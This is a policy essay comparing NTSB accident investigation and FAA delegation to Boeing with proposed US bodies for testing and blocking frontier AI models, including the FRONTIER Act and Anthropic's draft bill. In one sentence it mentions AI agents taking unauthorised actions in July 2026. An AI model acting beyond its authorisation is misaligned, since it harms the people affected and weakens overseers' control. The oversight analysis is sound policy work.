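Federal law also bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. But in 2007 the Congressional Research Service noted concerns that companies lobbied NTSB officials over the scope and language of findings.

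In July 2019 the NTSB said that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of the over 14,900 recommendations it had issued. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year. The NTSB also grades the responses itself, and it includes those from companies, states and foreign governments as well as federal regulators.

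The FAA's record looks a little worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation as unacceptably handled or replaced it after another crash. It was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of the 187 that remained open.

A regulator's refusal to adopt an accident investigator's recommendation can be disastrous. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB asked the FAA to require changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer arrange repairs voluntarily. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. The 1974 act that created a duty to answer NTSB recommendations in writing came too late for this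 case, and a written refusal would still have left the door unrepaired.

Other recommendations succeed slowly, by giving legislators arguments for a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* credits the agency's recommendations with building support for laws requiring positive train control, which can stop a train automatically. The NTSB began asking for such technology around 1970, and Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people.

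The response was much faster after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations that March. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB later published a comparison of its recommendations with a bill on collision-warning equipment, noting where the bill needed strengthening.

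The NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates, because a manufacturer usually understands its own aircraft best. The agency makes these companies formal parties to an investigation, with access to the evidence, but only the NTSB may release information and write the conclusions. When Boeing discussed one investigation with reporters in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigative material. An AI reviewer that relies on voluntary access could hardly punish a developer this way.

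### Manufacturers' employees who work for the FAA

Before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that the design meets safety standards. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of this work. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, often employed by a manufacturer, who reported to it directly. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an approved company run its own certification unit. The company manages and pays the unit's staff, who check designs and tests on the FAA's behalf.

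The FAA decides how much certification work to delegate and can take work back. But during the certification of the 737 MAX, the Boeing unit that did the delegated work had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45. The FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing at an early stage, and 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

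A good argument for some delegation is that the FAA could not easily hire specialists in every part of a modern airliner, and that Boeing's engineers know details an outsider might miss. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the system was effective and that the FAA should continue to delegate.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

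The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee published the most detailed American inquiry into the MAX crashes in September 2020. They obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and did not show that anyone had changed a finding about the MAX. Still, Boeing had evidence before the aircraft entered service that many of these employees felt pressured, and the public learned of it only after the crashes.

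The House investigators also found cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company did not pass information on to the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of these employees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. A separate review by American and foreign aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure, which it attributed partly to the employees' conflicting priorities.

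The FAA's decisions were also at fault. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the estimate became public only at a House hearing a year later. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. The same agency made the findings and decided what to do about them, so ending delegation would not have solved this problem.

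### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit, and members may contact the FAA directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about critical new design features before it delegates work on those features. The act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

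An expert panel created by the act interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had made interference and retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon. The NTSB found that four critical bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it also blamed ineffective FAA audits and enforcement. This was a manufacturing error, so it is little evidence of whether the act had improved the review of designs. But it does show a limit to taking work back from a company, because the FAA itself had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019 and still did not notice that the bolts were missing.

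The most direct evidence about the reform came in September 2025, when the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that it did not meet the standards. This allegedly happened between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after Congress passed the act. The FAA did discover the alleged pressure and propose a penalty, but the fine would equal less than half an hour of Boeing's sales, and the FAA gave Boeing back part of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates that same month.

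### The dismissal of Alvin Brown

On 5 May 2025, a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, to end his membership immediately. The email gave no reason, although the law allowed dismissal only for the same listed causes as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brown sued in June and later added a claim of racial discrimination. The administration argued that the restriction on dismissal was unconstitutional, according to Fortune (2025).

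Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed *Brown v. Trump* on 31 October 2026, following the Supreme Court's ruling that June on the Federal Trade Commission (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Friedrich held that NTSB members wield executive power, so Congress could not protect them from removal. The discrimination claim failed because Brown's removal was neutral on its face, but Friedrich left Brown free to bring it again. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case shows no appeal as of 16 November.

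This is only a trial court's decision, but it is discouraging for anyone designing an AI reviewer in the United States. The NTSB cannot regulate, so it had looked like one of the better candidates for the exception that the Supreme Court left open. It does, however, issue subpoenas and decide appeals by pilots and mariners against enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). A body that only tested models and published the results would lack such powers, but Congress could not rely on the courts to treat it differently.

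The White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, alleging misconduct. Inman called the dismissal political. Fortune (2026) noted that his removal left two members from each party and let Trump appoint a third Republican. By April, two of the four remaining members were serving past the end of their terms, which the law allows until a successor takes office. A president can replace such members without dismissing them. One of the two, Michael Graham, announced in August that he would retire in October, according to the NTSB (2026).

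There is no public evidence that the dismissals changed a finding. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18 per cent more than the year before, and continued to criticise the FAA. The court's decision also left intact the duties to publish recommendations and answer them. But the board's members vote on major reports, so a president who replaced enough members could influence the conclusions without changing those duties. A president could also exert influence through budgets and hiring rules. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 in 2024 to 416 in September 2025, partly because of a government-wide hiring freeze.

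### Two choices for AI review

An AI review body could be set up like the NTSB, with no say over whether a model is released. It would publish its findings, and the minister, department or regulator responsible would have to accept them or explain in writing why not. During the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, such a rule would have required the commerce secretary to respond publicly to CAISI's assessment. The deadline for responding would need to be much shorter than 90 days, because developers replace their models quickly. If a danger were urgent, the decision-maker might have to act first and give reasons within days.

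The split has drawbacks. A separate fact-finder may learn less about which evidence the decision-maker needs, and the DC-10 case shows that the decision-maker can reject good advice. But officials would find it harder to adjust the evidence to justify a decision they had already made, because another body would control that evidence.

The other choice is how far to rely on developers' own staff, who already do most of the testing of frontier models. Using auditors whom the companies choose and pay, as under the White House accord, still leaves a government dependent on the developers. A government could require a developer's testers to report serious findings directly to it, and use only its own testers for the most dangerous or unfamiliar capabilities. It would also need enough staff to repeat a sample of the developer's tests. Boeing's survey suggests another inexpensive safeguard: asking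 testers confidentially each year about pressure, and sending their answers to the review body as well as their employer.

However, accident investigation is a poor guide to testing AI models before release. The NTSB begins after a crash, when nobody disputes that something went wrong, and it can examine wreckage and flight recorders. An AI tester can rely only on experiments to predict harm that may never happen. The developer also has more reason to contest the finding than an airline does after a crash, because the finding could delay its launch.

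The NTSB's methods would transfer better to incidents that have already occurred, such as the AI agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026. The developer's logs would be the equivalent of a flight recorder, but the developer normally controls them and could delete them. Even in aviation, Boeing could not produce a record of the work in which its employees removed the door panel and left out the bolts. A law creating an AI accident investigator would therefore have to specify which logs developers must keep, and for how long.

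## Proposals for an independent AI commission or agency

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sits outside every government department. The US, UK and EU have not given their testers of frontier AI models the same position. The best-known American bills of 2026 would instead build on the existing role of the Commerce Department, whose secretary suspended two of Anthropic's models in June.

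The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which licensed private firms would check the largest developers. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own. Rasser, writing after the June suspension, wants a new security agency. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal body that would choose developers' auditors. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed both an independent licensing body and a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

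| Proposal | Place in government | Who would examine developers or models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023 | Independent oversight body | The body's own staff | Grant or refuse a licence |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | The department | Bar releases by developers that do not take part |
| Rasser, July 2026 | New agency with its own statute | The agency | Emergency remedies |
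| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Licensed private firms | Suspend a model by order |
| Clearinghouse, September 2026 | Federal clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | Accredit auditors and assign them |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Commerce Department | Registered private evaluators | Ask a court to block a model |

### From a licensing body to the Energy Department

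In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that a new agency should license the most capable models. The senators adopted the idea in a framework that September. Under it, developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To keep the licence, they would have to test models before release and report incidents. Altman's support helped the idea politically, but it also added to suspicion that OpenAI wanted licensing to hold back smaller rivals.

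The framework was only a page long and did not specify who would appoint the body's leaders, how long they would serve or who would fund it. It called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit movement between the body and the industry. The Federal Reserve has such a rule: its governors may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term. This prevents a bank from quickly rewarding a helpful governor with a job. Such a rule would be a greater burden on an AI reviewer, because many of the best jobs for model testers are at the companies they would be barred from joining.

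The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI models. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part. They would have to give the programme whatever it asked for, including source code, training data and weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully could still release its model even if it did terribly in the tests.

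The bill is strong on access but weak on most of the other five questions. The president can dismiss the energy secretary at will, and the programme would share the department's budget and chain of command. Developers would receive the test results and Congress would receive a summary, but the department would have no general duty to publish them.

The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, so they have secure buildings and staff who understand classified dangers. But the department also promotes AI. Through its Genesis Mission, launched in late 2025, it works with AI companies to speed up scientific research. Congress took responsibility for nuclear safety away from one of the department's predecessors because of a similar conflict.

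The senators have no product to sell, but both have built part of their reputation on confronting technology companies. In September 2026, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### A separate security agency

Rasser wants the government to have an option between ignoring a reported danger and shutting a model down. The agency would evaluate security risks by a standard process. It would have new emergency powers scaled to the size of the problem, safeguards against capture, and adequate funding. Over time, allied countries would recognise one another's reviews. Rasser denies that this is Anthropic's preferred policy, and would apply the same process to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta.

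Congress could settle most of the six questions well by statute. It could define the agency's job, give it a separate budget, require it to publish its findings and forbid instructions about them. Job security for the agency's leaders would be harder to guarantee. After the Supreme Court's June ruling, the president can probably dismiss at will the leaders of an agency that can suspend models.

Fixed terms would still help, because a president who wanted to replace a member early would have to dismiss them publicly. If members could serve only one term, they would have no reason to please whoever decides on reappointments. Congress could also leave the emergency power with a department and limit the agency to testing and reporting, which would give its leaders a stronger claim to protection from dismissal.

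### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The company must give this verifier unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, and the verifier must disclose any important limit on its access.

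Each report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to edit it first. The developer must then publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove material only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has a comparable duty to publish.

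The duty has gaps. The developer makes the first redactions, only officials can ask for a review of them, and the Commerce Department decides the dispute. Outsiders could not obtain the department's copy under freedom of information law. But state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, could opt in to receive reports, at least in redacted form.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, license the verifiers and order extra assessments. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Fees from large developers would cover only the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund the rest. The public half of the system would therefore have about as little formal protection from political pressure as CAISI has.

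The private verifiers are better protected because no politician can dismiss their staff, although the under secretary could threaten their licences. The Act also gives verifiers a good reason to be candid. A verifier can lose its licence for approving a developer's inadequate safeguards, unless it reported the weakness and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

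The Act's standard of safety is more troubling because it requires the verifier, a private firm hired by the developer, to judge as part of its finding whether the developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could help someone make a nerve agent but might also speed up the search for new antibiotics. Testing can measure how much the model helps with the nerve agent, but it cannot determine how many future patients would justify the risk. It would be better for the verifier to describe the danger and for an accountable official to weigh it against the benefits.

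The Act also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

### Who chooses the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its own licensed verifier. The licensing rules must address conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding sources, but they do not apply to the officials who grant the licences. Ordinary federal ethics law mostly limits how officials can lobby their old colleagues after they leave, and does not stop them from taking a job with a developer.

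Anthropic's draft bill is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Evaluators could also certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

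The clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Independent testing groups would benefit a good deal, since new ones could earn income without having to win over a developer.

A two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) provides good evidence for assigning auditors. They studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.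 Because the experiment changed several things at once, assignment may not explain all of the improvement. A chimney reading is also far easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model.

The proposal's weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. If five developers split the costs equally, one that disliked an audit could withdraw and remove 20 per cent of the funding. A compulsory fee, like the one listed American companies pay towards the board that oversees their financial auditors, would fix this. Randomly assigning auditors would also make it harder for a politically appointed head of the clearinghouse to send a favoured company a friendly auditor.

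### Blocking a model by order or through a court

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures. Both would also have private evaluators tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours, but they differ in what the department can do next.

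| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Federal judge |
| First step | Secretary issues a provisional order | Department petitions a court |
| What the court asks | Whether a final order was arbitrary or unlawful | Whether the government has proved its case |
| Model in the meantime | Suspended once the developer receives the order | Presumably still available |

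Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

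In June 2026, these rules would have required Lutnick to put his reasons in writing and send the order to Congress within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen all the information behind the order. It might also have argued that a jailbreak exposing minor, known flaws fell far below the threshold. But Lutnick could have picked the hearing officer, and courts could have reviewed the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The public might have learned little before the 18-day suspension ended, because the secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

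Anthropic's draft would protect a developer much better from a hostile secretary. Federal judges serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them, so they are among the most independent decision-makers in the American system. A judge would have made the government produce its evidence about Fable, and might well have found it too weak.

The same draft could make it very hard to block a dangerous model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Even a verified finding would be treated as evidence that the developer's lawyers and experts could dispute, before a judge with no testing staff. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said online that the bill made him "viscerally angry", points out that the draft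 does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

American workplace law has used both approaches for decades. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of that part of the mine at once. In most other workplaces, an inspector can only recommend that the labour secretary ask a court for an order. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses, workers in danger can sue to make the secretary act, which is a useful protection against inaction.

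The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. A verifier that discovers an imminent danger must refer it to the commerce secretary, who "may" issue an order and need not explain a decision not to. Anthropic's draft also relies on the department to start the case. Both designs therefore focus on preventing hasty action, but a secretary who wants to protect a favoured developer could ignore the referral. Congress could require the secretary to answer every referral in writing, as it requires the transportation secretary to do for the NTSB's recommendations. It could also combine the two approaches by letting the secretary suspend a model immediately, with the order lapsing unless a judge confirmed it within a couple of weeks.

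### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic had reasons to prefer a court. It had lost its two newest models to an unexplained order in June and was still in a dispute with the Pentagon. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

The draft was also weaker than the policy Anthropic had promoted in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for standards for independent evaluators and for a government power to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the October draft, the Commerce Department could never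 set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. A company spokesperson nevertheless said the bill expressed the June proposals.

Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic promised changes after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

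In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a tougher plan that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. These evaluators, like the inspectors stationed at nuclear reactors, could notice dangers long before a model was ready for release. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

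### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. A developer that helps write the rules can choose tests it already passes and thresholds that suit its own models. It can also afford the lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor. The agency will depend on it for data, expertise and perhaps fees.

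Sacks had made a related argument in September. As Bolt summarised it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), companies that think AI is moving too fast can slow down without Washington's permission. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Sacks is an investor, and investors usually prefer lighter rules, but that does not make his argument wrong.

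The developers also face suspicion from outside the political right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The entry-barrier argument is weak against the FRONTIER Act because the Act's most expensive duties apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue. A start-up would face far less regulation than Anthropic or OpenAI. Competition also weakens the case for slowing down voluntarily, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that carries on.

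Weak auditing is a more likely form of capture. Anthropic's leaked draft is evidence of a developer lobbying for looser rules on evaluators than those in the bill already before Congress. The draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because Congress has not adopted it and Anthropic has agreed to revise it. But it suggests that legislators should ask who drafted each clause, even when the company has a reputation for caution.

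Rasser replies that companies already have too much influence when the government lacks its own reviewer, and this is persuasive about what happened in June. But a weak agency could make matters worse by officially endorsing claims it had not tested. The clearinghouse and the FRONTIER Act offer the most specific protection. Under the clearinghouse proposal, developers could not choose their auditors, and under the FRONTIER Act, lenient verifiers could lose their licences.

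### A tool for whoever is in power

People who worry about political misuse can point to the dismissals at the nuclear regulator and the NTSB, and to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department had to rely on a doubtful reading of export law. A new statute would give the same officials a power designed for the purpose, and its use would be much harder to challenge in court. A president could use it against a critic, or let companies know it was available.

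Rasser accepts that politicians could abuse the agency but notes that officials already exert pressure in private, and argues for building something better insulated from political pressure than the present arrangement. The FRONTIER Act includes one such safeguard. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other method.

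The limit would have helped Anthropic in June, but officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation, for example, did not depend on a claim that Anthropic's models were about to cause a disaster.

The Federation of American Scientists would answer the objection by moving technical judgement out of government. It argues that the Supreme Court has weakened expert agencies through its June ruling on dismissals and through *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Private auditors would be harder for a president to control, provided the government could not pick them case by case or withdraw their accreditation for a finding it disliked.

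### Too few experts and too many reviewers

The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new under secretary's duties, which include writing rules for verifiers, licensing them, reading confidential reports of incidents and risks, reviewing the Act's thresholds and advising on emergency orders. CAISI, the obvious source of staff, is small and poorly funded. An under secretary with a staff of a few dozen would probably accept most of what the verifiers wrote.

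A fair argument for private verifiers is that they could pay more than the government, but they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, CAISI and the British institute. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of another proposed framework, noted that certified assessors and agreed ways to measure loss of control did not yet exist. Licensing verifiers cannot create competent testers, though a guaranteed market might attract them over several years.

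Developers could also have to answer the same questions many times. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would need both an annual compliance audit and a verifier. It might also give models to CAISI, the National Security Agency and the British institute, answer requests from the European Commission and hire an auditor under the White House accord. Some repetition is useful because one office may report a finding that another suppresses, but entering the same facts on six different forms is not useful. Rasser's plan for allied countries to recognise one another's reviews would reduce the burden, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

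### State laws as the price of a federal one

Developers probably want that last provision most. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the provision's targets. A single national standard has advantages, since a model's risks are the same in every state. But the federal replacement would depend on an official whom the commerce secretary can dismiss, and state attorneys general would lose the power to enforce their states' disclosure laws.

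There could also be a gap between the old rules and the new ones. As written, the ban on state laws would apply as soon as the Act passed, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the first suitable one was licensed, and that licensing might take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology warned about this order of events. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent was working.

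LawAI called an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it in that form. LawAI wanted stronger federal powers and a narrower limit on the states. Anthropic's October draft would limit the states more than the FRONTIER Act would, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

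Senators discussed a similar exchange in September 2026. They considered requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, and the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold were unsure in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.
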